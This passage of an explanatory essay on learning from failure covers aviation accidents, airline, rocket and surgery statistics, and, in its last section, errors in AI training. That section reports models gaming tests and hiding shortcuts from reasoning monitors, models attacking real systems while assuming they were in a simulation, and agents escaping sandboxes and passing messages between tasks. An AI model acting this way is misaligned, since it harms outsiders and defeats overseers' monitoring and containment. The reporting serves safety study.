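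Reports of this kind have advantages over crashes because incidents are much more common and the pilots survive to explain what they were thinking. When Reynard was writing, people admitted to human error in more than 70 per cent of reports. The system now receives over 10,000 reports in a typical month and has received more than 2.3 million in total, according to its newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*.

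Voluntary incident reports are less useful for measuring danger. NASA does not check whether they are true, as its *ASRS Database Online* warns, and people choose what to report. If reports of an error double, pilots may be making it twice as often, or they may have become more willing to admit it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and the months between two crashes

Boeing gave the 737 MAX software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by adjusting the tail. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the wing met the air. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, the software could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

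On 28 October 2018, a wrongly calibrated sensor that mechanics had fitted to a Lion Air aircraft in Indonesia caused a motor to move the tail when it should not have. The crew used switches to turn off the motor and flew on to Jakarta. Indonesia's investigators later found that the crew's written report left out important details, including their use of the switches. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft, met the same fault and did not find the switches in time. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

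Boeing and the FAA soon understood the basic mechanism. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots to use the switches if a faulty sensor caused the nose to drop. The directive did not mention MCAS, but Boeing described the system to airlines a few days later and began to rewrite its software.

In December the FAA estimated that, without a permanent fix, there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of some 4,800 aircraft. The FAA assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A committee of the US House of Representatives later made the estimate public.

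The estimate of fifteen crashes covered several decades. If each aircraft flies for 30 years, the fleet would fly for 144,000 aircraft-years, with one crash for every 9,600. About 350 aircraft were in service that winter, so the chance of a crash in the next four months or so was only a little over 1 per cent. Someone who trusted the estimate could think there was time to fix the problem without grounding the fleet.

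On 10 March 2019 a 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people aboard. A sensor had failed soon after take-off. The crew used the switches to turn off the motor that moved the tail, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days. Two crashes within two years of the model entering service strongly suggest that the estimate was far too low, whereas one could have been bad luck.

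The weakest part of the estimate was its assumption about pilots, which a simulator could have tested cheaply. In September 2019 the NTSB reported that Boeing had studied how pilots would respond to the movement of the tail, but had not simulated a failed sensor with all the other alarms it would set off. The House committee found a more direct warning from 2012, when one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to such a movement in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

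A simulator could probably have prevented the first crash. The second was even more clearly preventable, because Boeing and the FAA already knew the mechanism and grounding the fleet would have cost only money. The mistake was to let passengers fly while the fix depended on an assumption that nobody had properly tested. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once each time they detected a high angle of attack. The FAA also required pilots to train for the failure in a simulator before the aircraft returned to service.

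### The collision over Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River, past Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. A regional jet flown by PSA Airlines was turning to land on runway 33. The two aircraft collided about half a mile from the airport, killing all 67 people aboard.

The helicopter route ran beneath the path to the runway. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, a helicopter at the highest permitted altitude, 200 feet, could pass about 75 feet below a landing airliner. Controllers relied on the helicopter pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. On this flight the instructor pilot twice said he could see the jet, but investigators concluded that he had not positively identified it. Twenty seconds before impact, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but one of the helicopter pilots happened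 to press the transmit button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked those words.

The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) attributes the extra height partly to the Army's failure to make sure pilots knew how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

According to the preliminary report, an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of these close calls, about two a month, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

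None of these ended in a collision, but that was only weak evidence that the arrangement worked. Airliners made 944,179 take-offs and landings in that period. When n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3/n, so this record was still consistent with almost one collision a year. The airport's longer history was more reassuring, but traffic had been increasing. Investigators found that controllers and pilots had gradually come to treat visual separation as the normal way to keep helicopters and airliners apart, much as Dillon and Tinsley's volunteers took more risks after reading about near misses.

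The NTSB put the FAA's decisions first in its list of causes. The FAA had placed the route too close to the runway's approach path, had not done the regular reviews its rules required, and had failed to act on data and recommendations about the danger. Controllers had repeatedly raised concerns. The board also blamed overreliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, and the heavy workload of a controller handling both helicopters and airliners. It made 50 new recommendations.

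An application on their tablets could have warned the helicopter crew 48 seconds before the collision. But Army pilots did not usually watch their tablets while flying low along these routes, and their helmets could not play the warning sound.

In March 2025 the NTSB urgently recommended closing the dangerous part of the route whenever aircraft were using that runway. Three days later, about six weeks after the crash, the FAA removed that part from the charts altogether. Of the four cases, this is the one from which investigators learned the least that was new. The main lesson was already in the records before the crash, and the FAA could have acted on it by changing the charts.

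### Judging warnings after a crash

Few other kinds of evidence can show how an accident happened in as much detail as these reports. The Comet researchers traced a disaster to the corner of a window and reproduced the same kind of failure in a tank. The human causes are usually less certain. Reynard pointed out that pilots often die in accidents and that survivors may fear lawsuits, so investigators have to infer from incomplete facts why people acted as they did.

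Anyone who reads an accident report already knows the outcome. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. People tended to think that the ending they were given was the one to expect all along, even when he asked them to ignore it. This effect, called hindsight bias, makes a warning look clearer than it was to people who had many other warnings to consider.

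In its first quarter, in 1976, the reporting system received 1,464 reports, and its staff sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards, according to Billings. If one of those hazards had caused a crash the following year, its bulletin would have looked like an obvious warning, even though it was one of 130 sent that quarter.

Hindsight bias does not excuse every decision, since the FAA made its estimate for the 737 MAX before the second crash and the close calls over the Potomac were on record before the collision. But the several pilots whom United asked about the Dulles chart had all read it correctly, so it was reasonable for the airline to think that one crew had simply made a mistake.

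Case reports also can't show how often people learn from errors that do little harm, because investigators mostly study cases where people failed to learn. Suppose 100 airports have frequent close calls and one of them has a collision. Investigators at that airport will find the earlier warnings and ask why nobody acted. They would need to study the other 99 airports to know how serious such warnings usually are. Some of those airports may have been lucky, and others may have fixed the problem.

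The FAA and others replied to 108 of the first 130 warning bulletins, and in 70 cases someone was taking action. Nobody knows how many crashes, if any, that action prevented, because a crash that doesn't happen can't be investigated.

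## Statistics from airlines, rocket launches and surgery

Taleb's claim that each plane crash makes the next one less likely is about a whole industry, so counts of every flight can test it better than reports on single crashes. In 2024 Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published worldwide death rates for airline passengers, covering both accidents and deliberate attacks. MIT News' *Study* lists them:

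| Period | Passenger boardings for each death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk to passengers fell by about 7 per cent a year, roughly halving every decade. It was about 39 times higher in the first period than in the last.

The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted eight fatal accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025, with 394 deaths on board. The United Nations aviation agency, ICAO, counts only scheduled flights, and recorded four fatal accidents and 387 deaths that year. Its rate of 78 deaths per billion passengers equals one death for every 12.8 million passengers, close to Barnett and Reig Torra's latest figure.

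A single year's death toll is weak evidence of a trend, because one crash can cause most of the deaths. Air India flight 171 accounted for 241 of the 394 deaths aboard aircraft that year. IATA also publishes a measure that counts each crash by the share of people aboard who died, regardless of the aircraft's size. In IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), the five-year average of this measure falls from 0.21 per million flights in 2012–2016 to 0.12 in 2015–2019, and is still 0.12 in 2021–2025. Progress may have slowed, but fatal crashes are now so rare that the lack of further decline could easily be chance.

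### What else made flying safer

The death rate fell while the industry's experience of crashes grew, as Taleb would expect. But the total number of past crashes can only rise, and over the same decades engines became more reliable, simulators more realistic and regulators stricter. The figures would look much the same if better engines had caused the entire decline and nobody had learned anything from a crash.

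Barnett credits several causes, including collision-avoidance systems, training and the work of bodies such as the FAA and the NTSB. Nobody can calculate from the trend how much each contributed. The causes overlap, since some of the technology and rules exist because of crashes. The ground-warning devices that followed the crash of TWA Flight 514, for example, are both better technology and a lesson from an accident.

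Differences between countries show that available lessons are not enough to make flying safe. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by their safety records. In 2018–2022, passengers in the worst group were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the best, although airlines everywhere can read the same published accident reports. Barnett suggests that the worst group could catch up faster by applying what others have already learned. Applying those lessons takes inspectors and money, and ICAO lists the fixing of known safety problems among the weakest parts of national oversight.

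Lessons from some accidents are never published. IATA found that countries had completed only 63 per cent of the required reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023, and only 19 per cent in Africa. The highest rate was 81 per cent, in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries. Yet that region's fatality risk was nearly five times the world average in 2021–2025, so completing reports does not guarantee safer flying.

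### Do airlines improve after their own accidents?

Researchers can separate learning from general progress by comparing airlines that have had different accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents at 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997. They asked whether an airline learns more from accidents with varied causes or from repeated accidents with the same cause.

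They sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and faulty maintenance, and measured variety with the formula

variety = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An accident with two mechanical causes and one pilot error scores 0.64, while one with a mechanical cause, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10. For each airline they combined the previous three years, giving the most recent year the most weight. They then used regression, a method that estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding others constant. They held constant the airline's size, age and profits, the number and severity of its past events, and the growth of the industry.

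Airlines whose accidents and incidents had more varied causes had fewer of them later. The average was about 4 events per 100,000 departures, and an increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes across an airline's events was associated with about 1.7 fewer. Pilot errors also became less common. Haunschild and Sullivan think that varied causes push an airline to look beyond the last person who made a mistake. An airline executive told them about a pilot who took off without removing ice and a maintenance crew that forgot to replace engine covers. The two accidents seemed unrelated until the airline realised that both came from pressure to depart on time.

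The benefit of varied accidents was mainly limited to "specialist" airlines, which fly few types of aircraft. "Generalists", which have mixed fleets, did not improve more after varied accidents. Their accident rates fell as the whole industry flew more miles, and the researchers attributed this decline to better technology, new rules and other airlines' experience. The study therefore suggests that many large airlines improved for reasons other than the variety of their own accidents.

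Variety is also hard to separate from quantity. An airline with one single-cause accident scores zero for variety, while one with twenty accidents will almost certainly score well above zero. The correlation between the variety of an airline's events and their number was 0.82, close to the maximum of 1. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but their estimate depends on that adjustment being accurate.

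Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, tested whether US airlines learn from near misses as well as accidents. They used data from 1990 to 2007 and compared each airline with its own record, so that airlines that were always safer would not distort the results. Airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after other near misses. This fits the laboratory finding that people relax after a lucky escape unless it looks like a disaster that almost happened.

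According to a university's account of the study of 64 airlines, published by Newswise, the obviously dangerous events were of kinds that had led to accidents before, such as a fire on board or ice on the wings. Airlines paid less attention to kinds that had not yet caused an accident, such as an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should have been stationary. If that is right, airlines do learn from near misses, but mostly after another airline has had an accident of the same kind. Some of the neglected events may have been harmless, though. Madsen notes that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 per cent of flights, and no airline could investigate them all as if they were crashes.

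### Rockets that fail more often

Rockets fail far more often than airliners, which gives researchers more failures to study. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai examined more than 4,600 attempts to reach orbit between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. They found that organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later, while past successes brought little improvement. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, summarises their 2010 paper.

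Madsen and Desai also estimated that, after a year, organisations kept 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from successes. Nobody can observe this knowledge directly, so the percentages describe how quickly past launches stopped predicting later ones in the model. The size of a failure also affected how much organisations learned, and they learned poorly from small failures and near misses.

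However, *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* (Todd, Feast and colleagues, 2024) put the industry's overall failure rate at more than 5 per cent and found no significant improvement in fifty years. Madsen and Desai's result may still hold, because new companies and new rockets keep arriving with faults of their own. But many old faults also recur. A writer in The Space Review who built a database of launch failures for the US Air Force concluded that for about 20 years engineers had only found new ways to repeat old failures. After a wiring fault destroyed a Delta rocket in 1986, special teams inspected the wiring of other rockets and developed tools to protect it, but according to The Space Review, the same type of fault destroyed another rocket 12 years later.

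Failure rates can also fall without anyone learning. New companies launching new rockets almost always had a failure in their first two launches, but only about a third of their third launches failed. An analysis in The Space Review attributes this drop as much to companies closing after failures as to companies learning from them.

Suppose 50 companies build good rockets that fail 10 per cent of the time, and 50 build bad ones that fail 90 per cent of the time. Half of all first launches fail. If the companies whose launches failed all close, 45 companies with good rockets and 5 with bad ones remain, and 18 per cent of their next launches fail. The failure rate has dropped by almost two-thirds, although no company has improved its rocket.

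### How random data can look like learning

Field researchers who watch organisations at work often find that they learn little from failure, while statistical studies often find that they learn a lot. Victor Bennett and Jason Snyder, in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, argued that a common statistical method may explain part of the disagreement. The method predicts whether each attempt will fail from running totals of everything that came before:

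chance of failure = a + b × (successes so far) + c × (failures so far)

If c is negative, an organisation with more past failures is less likely to fail again, and researchers conclude that it has learned from them.

Bennett and Snyder tested the method on data in which learning was impossible. A computer generated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure regardless of earlier results, so b and c should both have been zero. In their main example, which contained six failures, b was +0.00014 and c was −0.031. This value of c meant that each past failure seemed to lower the chance of another by 3.1 percentage points, more than three times the true risk of 1 per cent.

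To see why, imagine an organisation that succeeds 99 times and then fails. Its success total climbs from 0 to 99 while its failure total stays at 0. The failure total then rises to 1 and stays there through the next run of successes, until another failure. Each run must end in a failure, because only a failure changes the failure total.

So when the method compares attempts with the same number of past failures, the one that fails is always the one with the most past successes. Success therefore appears to make failure more likely, and b is positive, even though the true risk is not rising. A positive b would predict an ever higher risk as successes accumulate, so c has to be negative to lower the prediction after each failure, which looks exactly like learning.

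The usual test for chance results does not catch the mistake, because it assumes that the influence of any one lucky or unlucky result eventually fades. In a running total, that influence is permanent, which statisticians call a unit root problem. Bennett and Snyder generated 1,000 sets of random data and found that a test meant to give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time gave one in nearly half of them. More data did not help, as the false signal was about as strong with ten million attempts as with a thousand.

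### What the liver transplants showed

Bennett and Snyder then studied US liver transplants from 1989 to 2011. They counted a transplant as a failure if the patient died on the day of the operation or the day after, which happened in about 1.1 per cent of cases. Running totals were complete only for hospitals that started transplants in 1989 or later, which left 41,704 operations at 99 hospitals.

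When the researchers applied the usual method to these data, each past death appeared to lower the risk to later patients by about 0.17 percentage points, and the result was highly statistically significant. But when they assigned the deaths at random, so that no learning was possible, the same method produced an apparent reduction of 0.35 points, about twice as large.

They proposed counting only failures within a fixed number of recent attempts and leaving out the running total of successes. On random data, which contain no learning, this method found none on average. When they added a real effect, with each failure in the last five attempts cutting the risk by one percentage point, the method detected it.

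An analysis of about 111,600 transplants at 154 hospitals, using a simple version of the new method, found no sign of improvement. If the previous patient had died within a day, the next patient's risk was about 0.7 percentage points higher, a relative increase of roughly 70 per cent, though the estimate was imprecise. Deaths two to ten transplants earlier generally made no difference.

This is good evidence against quick improvement at the hospital level, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of learning. The records did not include which surgeon operated, so a different surgeon may have done the next operation. A hospital that spent a year retraining its staff could improve long after the next ten transplants. Deaths can also cluster for unrecorded reasons, such as a run of very sick patients or a shortage of experienced nurses, which could hide a small benefit from learning.

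### Which earlier findings are in doubt

Madsen and Desai's study of rockets is more open to this criticism than the others described here. It used running totals of successes and failures, and its main result, that failures help while successes do not, resembles what the method produces from random data. Its estimates of how long knowledge lasts and how the size of a failure matters rest on the same kind of model. However, Bennett and Snyder did not reanalyse the launches. They accept that the extra variables in such studies may weaken the problem, and that organisations may really learn from failure.

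They also list Haunschild and Sullivan's airline study among those with similar methods. The flaw is less likely to affect its main result, because that result concerns the variety of causes rather than the number of failures. The study also uses a three-year window, so old events drop out instead of accumulating. A study of heart surgeons by Staats and Gino used running totals but found the opposite pattern, with surgeons doing better after their own successes and worse after their own failures. The flaw biases results in the other direction, so it is a poor explanation for this finding.

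The critique did not cover the near-miss study by Madsen and colleagues. The study's finding about near misses is less vulnerable to the mistake with runs, which arises when researchers use past failures to predict more failures of the same kind. An airline's near misses and other airlines' crashes are different events from the accidents Madsen and colleagues were predicting. General progress could still distort the results, since other airlines' crashes add up over the same years in which flying becomes safer for other reasons.

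### Newer studies of surgery

In *Learning from failure in healthcare*, Van Gestel, Müller and Bosmans (2017) studied the first 860 operations in Belgium in which doctors replaced a heart valve by threading a new one through a blood vessel or a small cut. A patient's death lowered the next patient's risk of dying by 6 to 11 percentage points, according to a passage quoted by Healthcare Economist (2018), but the effect was brief and did not change how fast doctors improved over the long run.

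If a hospital's record is short, comparing its results after a death with its own average can make it seem to have learned when it hasn't. Suppose a hospital treats 20 patients and one dies by chance. Its average death rate is 5 per cent, so the next patient, who survives, has done better than average even though nothing has changed. Van Gestel and colleagues used methods designed to correct for this, which makes their result more credible than a simple comparison.

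Doctors may also have become more careful for a while, or chosen easier patients. In *Systematic review of psychological, emotional and behavioural impacts of surgical incidents*, a British surgeon said that he and his colleagues were less likely to perform the same type of operation after an incident, and admitted that this might not be best for patients. Such avoidance is an example of the hot stove effect. A surgeon who turns away difficult cases can have fewer deaths without operating any better, and the patients who miss a useful operation do not appear in the surgeon's results. Kidney surgeons in *The impact of perioperative adverse events on kidney transplant surgeons* were aware of the risk of overcorrecting after a single bad case and tried to avoid it.

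*The effect of failure on performance over time* found nearly the reverse of the Belgian pattern. It followed 4,306 heart operations at a large European hospital over five years. After a patient died, performance got worse in the short term and better in the long term. The researchers measured performance by how long patients stayed in hospital, so a surgeon could score worse without losing more patients. The three surgical studies covered different operations and used different measures, so they can all be right, but they do not support any general rule about how much surgeons learn from a death.

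### Do large failures teach more?

The same fault did very different amounts of damage on two NASA space shuttle missions. In 2002 foam insulation broke off *Atlantis* during launch and damaged a booster rocket, but the mission succeeded and NASA investigated little. Foam also broke off *Columbia* during its launch the following January, and the crew of seven died. Investigators went through 30,000 documents, interviewed more than 200 people and recommended 29 changes, according to strategy+business.

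The *Columbia* disaster proved for the first time that loose foam could destroy a shuttle. But much of what NASA learned came from the investigation, and it could have started one after *Atlantis*. In *Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010), Desai draws a similar lesson from the study of rockets and advises organisations to analyse small failures and near misses instead of waiting for large ones.

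The airline studies partly support the idea that attention matters more than damage. Airlines improved after near misses that did little harm, as long as the danger was obvious. In Haunschild and Sullivan's data, airlines with more severe past events later had more accidents and incidents, perhaps because they were more dangerous to begin with. But among specialist airlines, more severe events were associated with fewer later accidents and incidents.

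Large failures probably teach more in practice than small ones mainly because organisations investigate them harder and find the results harder to ignore. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these studies measured how thoroughly an organisation had investigated each event. Airlines could test it by randomly picking some minor incidents, investigating them as they would a crash, and checking whether similar incidents then became rarer.

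## Errors during the training and testing of AI systems

AI developers can study far more of their minor errors than airlines can, because a computer can record every error a program makes in training and use it to adjust the program. Developers also try to keep these errors where they do no harm, such as on a simulated road or a sealed-off computer. In 2026 several AI companies discovered that they had not sealed off some of these computers.

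### Why reinforcement learning takes so many errors

Reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which programs learn from rewards, repeats a short cycle:

1. The program receives a description of its situation, such as the angles of a robot's joints or the text of a programming task.
2. It chooses an action, partly at random, so it sometimes tries things that don't look best so far.
3. The situation changes, and a scoring rule gives the program a reward, which may stay at zero until the task is over.
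4. The training algorithm adjusts the program so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely, and actions followed by less become rarer.

The reward shows how well an attempt went, but not which action was wrong or which action would have been better. If a task needs ten correct choices in a row, each between two options, a program that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. If the task needs twenty, the program succeeds about once in a million attempts.

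A model can keep learning from errors after it first succeeds at a task. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a training method in which a language model attempts the same task several times and the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successes are 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing. Developers who use this method therefore need tasks that the model still often gets wrong.

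AI systems can go through an enormous number of trials in simulation. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) took a program that could not drive at all and trained it by having it share simulated roads with copies of itself for 1.6 billion kilometres (about a billion miles). A single machine with eight graphics processors could simulate 42 years of driving in an hour. In the United States, about 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven, so ordinary drivers, who already know how to drive, would be involved in about a dozen deaths over the same distance.

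Language models that use computers train in sandboxes, which are software environments that developers have closed off from other systems. A model might get a copy of a faulty program and a set of tests that the repaired version should pass. If the model deletes the wrong files, the developers throw the copy away and make another.

### The reality gap

A simulator never matches the world exactly. The difference, known as the reality gap, can hide errors that will occur in real conditions or create errors that occur only in simulation. For example, a robot trained in simulation may learn a stride that relies on more grip than a real floor provides, and then fall over in the laboratory.

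In *ASAP*, He, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot to perform athletic movements in a simulator, but the real robot did not respond to commands quite as the simulated one had. They recorded the real robot's movements, trained a second program to estimate the difference, added that correction to the simulator and trained the robot's controller again. This reduced the gap between intended and actual movement by up to 52.7 per cent.

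Correcting the simulator required trials on real hardware, which overheated motors and damaged two robots. Real data were so hard to collect that the team corrected only the ankle joints when working with the real robot. Nearly all of the robot's errors were cheap, but the researchers needed some expensive ones to find out where the simulator was wrong.

An older remedy is to vary the simulator instead of making it more accurate. Developers change the friction, weights and lighting from one attempt to the next, so that real conditions may resemble one more variation. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand this way to turn a Rubik's cube, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The real hand completed 60 per cent of moderately hard scrambles but only 20 per cent of the hardest.

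More recent work often combines real and simulated experience. In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) taught robots to handle objects from both real and simulated demonstrations. Adding the simulated ones improved performance on real tasks by an average of 38 per cent, even when the simulation differed noticeably from the real scene. The robots copied demonstrations rather than learning from rewards, but the result shows that an inaccurate simulator can still be useful if learners also get some real experience.

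A good result in simulation is much weaker evidence when nobody has checked it in the real world. The self-taught driving program averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. On a real road it would also have to deal with dirty sensors and with people doing things the simulator's designers never thought of.

### Learning with a limit on harm

Research on safe exploration aims to limit harmful actions while a program is still learning. In the theorems on unrecoverable errors, the learner had a mentor or a safe way to abstain. In experiments, the program more often has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average harm below a set limit.

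One common method subtracts a penalty from the reward, so that each attempt scores reward − λ × cost. Suppose a robot can cross a room by a short route with reward 30 and cost 50, or by a long route with reward 20 and cost 10. If λ is 0.1, the short route scores 25 and the long one 19. If λ is 0.5, they score 5 and 15. The algorithm raises λ when the robot's cost is over its budget and lowers λ when the cost is under it. In this example, the robot switches to the long route once λ passes 0.25.

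*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) set the pattern for later tests. Simulated robots had to reach goals, press buttons and push boxes without touching hazards. The benchmark measured the reward and safety violations (recorded as "cost") of the robots' final behaviour, as well as the average rate of violations throughout training. Ordinary algorithms earned the most reward but ran through the hazards. Algorithms with an adjustable penalty kept violations near a set limit but earned less reward. A third type, designed to respect the limit at every step of learning, often exceeded it.

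A limit on the average can still allow a lot of harm. The benchmark's limit was 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step attempt, and the simpler robots trained for 10 million steps. A robot that stayed exactly at the limit throughout training would have taken 250,000 unsafe steps. That is harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable from a delivery robot on a pavement. The program also has to enter some hazards to learn how harmful they are, so this method is poorly suited to fatal ones.

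Yarden As and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent safety violations when a robot trained in simulation first operates in the real world. In *SPiDR*, they trained robots in many variations of a simulated world and treated uncertainty about which variation was right as an extra danger, so the robots learned to be most careful where the simulator was least reliable. On real hardware, the method kept a small race car and a four-legged robot within their safety limits, and both still performed well. The method works only if the variations, which researchers have to choose in advance, cover the real conditions.

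### Penalising the errors that show

AI systems also learn to exploit flaws in the scoring rule, which developers call reward hacking. For example, a model rewarded when a repaired program passes certain tests may alter the tests instead. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and when they are about to take a shortcut, they often write that down. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a 2025 OpenAI study by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, found that a second model could catch far more reward hacking by reading this reasoning than by looking only at actions and results. The second model could be weaker than the one it was checking.

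OpenAI researchers strongly penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed a shortcut. The model kept cheating but stopped writing about it in its reasoning.

The penalty would have seemed to work to anyone who counted only the shortcuts the model wrote about. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers not to put strong pressure on written reasoning, so that it stays useful as a warning.

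When a model is penalized for writing that it is taking a shortcut, it can avoid the penalty by not taking the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. The training algorithm reinforces either behavior. The second is often easier, because leaving out a sentence is easier than solving a hard problem without the shortcut.

Penalising an AI model for its mistakes can train it to conceal them, because the training algorithm makes any behaviour that avoids the penalty more common. Pilots also kept quiet about mistakes when they feared losing their licences, but a model can learn to do this without fear.

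### Simulated targets that turned out to be real

In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that three cybersecurity tests had harmed outsiders. It later found a fourth case and analysed the incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The models were told they had no internet access, but an outside company had misconfigured the test environment, so they could reach real systems.

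According to Anthropic, in the most serious case a model called Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library that programmers around the world use. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system, realised that its surroundings were real and stopped. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems, after trying and failing to abandon its task.

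*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's first account, treated the events as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, so they seemed to have attacked real targets by mistake. Researchers then restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that its surroundings were real made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to the models' biased reasoning and recklessness, and regrets having relied so heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs.

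Training in which errors do no harm may have contributed to this. Most of the websites and applications that models use in training are imitations, so a model that concludes it is in a simulation is usually right. Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore tend to draw that conclusion when they are unsure. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training attempts, the model justified a reckless or dishonest action by saying that its surroundings were simulated. In one attempt, it had to buy a ticket and used a colleague's payment card, reasoning that nothing was real.

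A learner that practises only where mistakes do no damage may learn that damage doesn't matter, which would be a serious drawback of practising this way. The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. Anthropic found no single cause for this behaviour, and it became less common as Mythos 5's training went on. If training were rewarding it, one might expect it to become more common.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The version without this practice did slightly worse on cheap tests of its behaviour before release, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it more pleasant to use, and now calls releasing it a mistake. In a later experiment, Anthropic started from a point midway through training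 and added more practice of this kind. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

Meta and Google also confirmed in 2026 that their models had accidentally entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

### OpenAI's pauses and training without the internet

OpenAI's most serious case came in July 2026, when its models got out of a controlled test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer.

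A second pause followed a much smaller error. On 20 September an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, was practising research questions with a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network's filters and sent a question to a chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI had prepared a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the training was safe. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that, in this safety case, it had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would notice if it did.

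The monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member responded three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI decided to start a new run rather than resume training that model.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October after an error that did little damage, a question to a chatbot. NASA did far less after foam damaged a booster on *Atlantis*. However, OpenAI had just been through the July break-in. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) also reports that the company announced the pause only hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. Airlines, too,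 paid most attention to near misses of kinds that had already caused accidents. The September response is therefore some evidence that a company will act on a minor error, but not that it would have done so without an earlier, more harmful one.

In November the company set out its new rules in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. They divide a model's life into three stages and require a safety review before each move to the next:

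| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees, in their ordinary work | The model's own training, automatic filters, monitoring |
| Public release | Customers | The model's own training, automatic filters, investigation of misuse |

OpenAI does not yet think that training a model to behave well is enough to prevent harm during research, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safety measures. Its most advanced models now train without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system stops the job and calls security staff. A central control can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher who wrote the program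 did not include a way to stop it.

OpenAI also uses its strongest models to look for ways out of its sandbox. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models escaped from some strengthened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and passed messages between tasks that should have been separate. This is trial and error applied to the sandbox itself, and a hole found this way does far less harm than one found through a break-in. The testing had not found every weakness by October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* notes that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had just discovered several more in OpenAI's systems.

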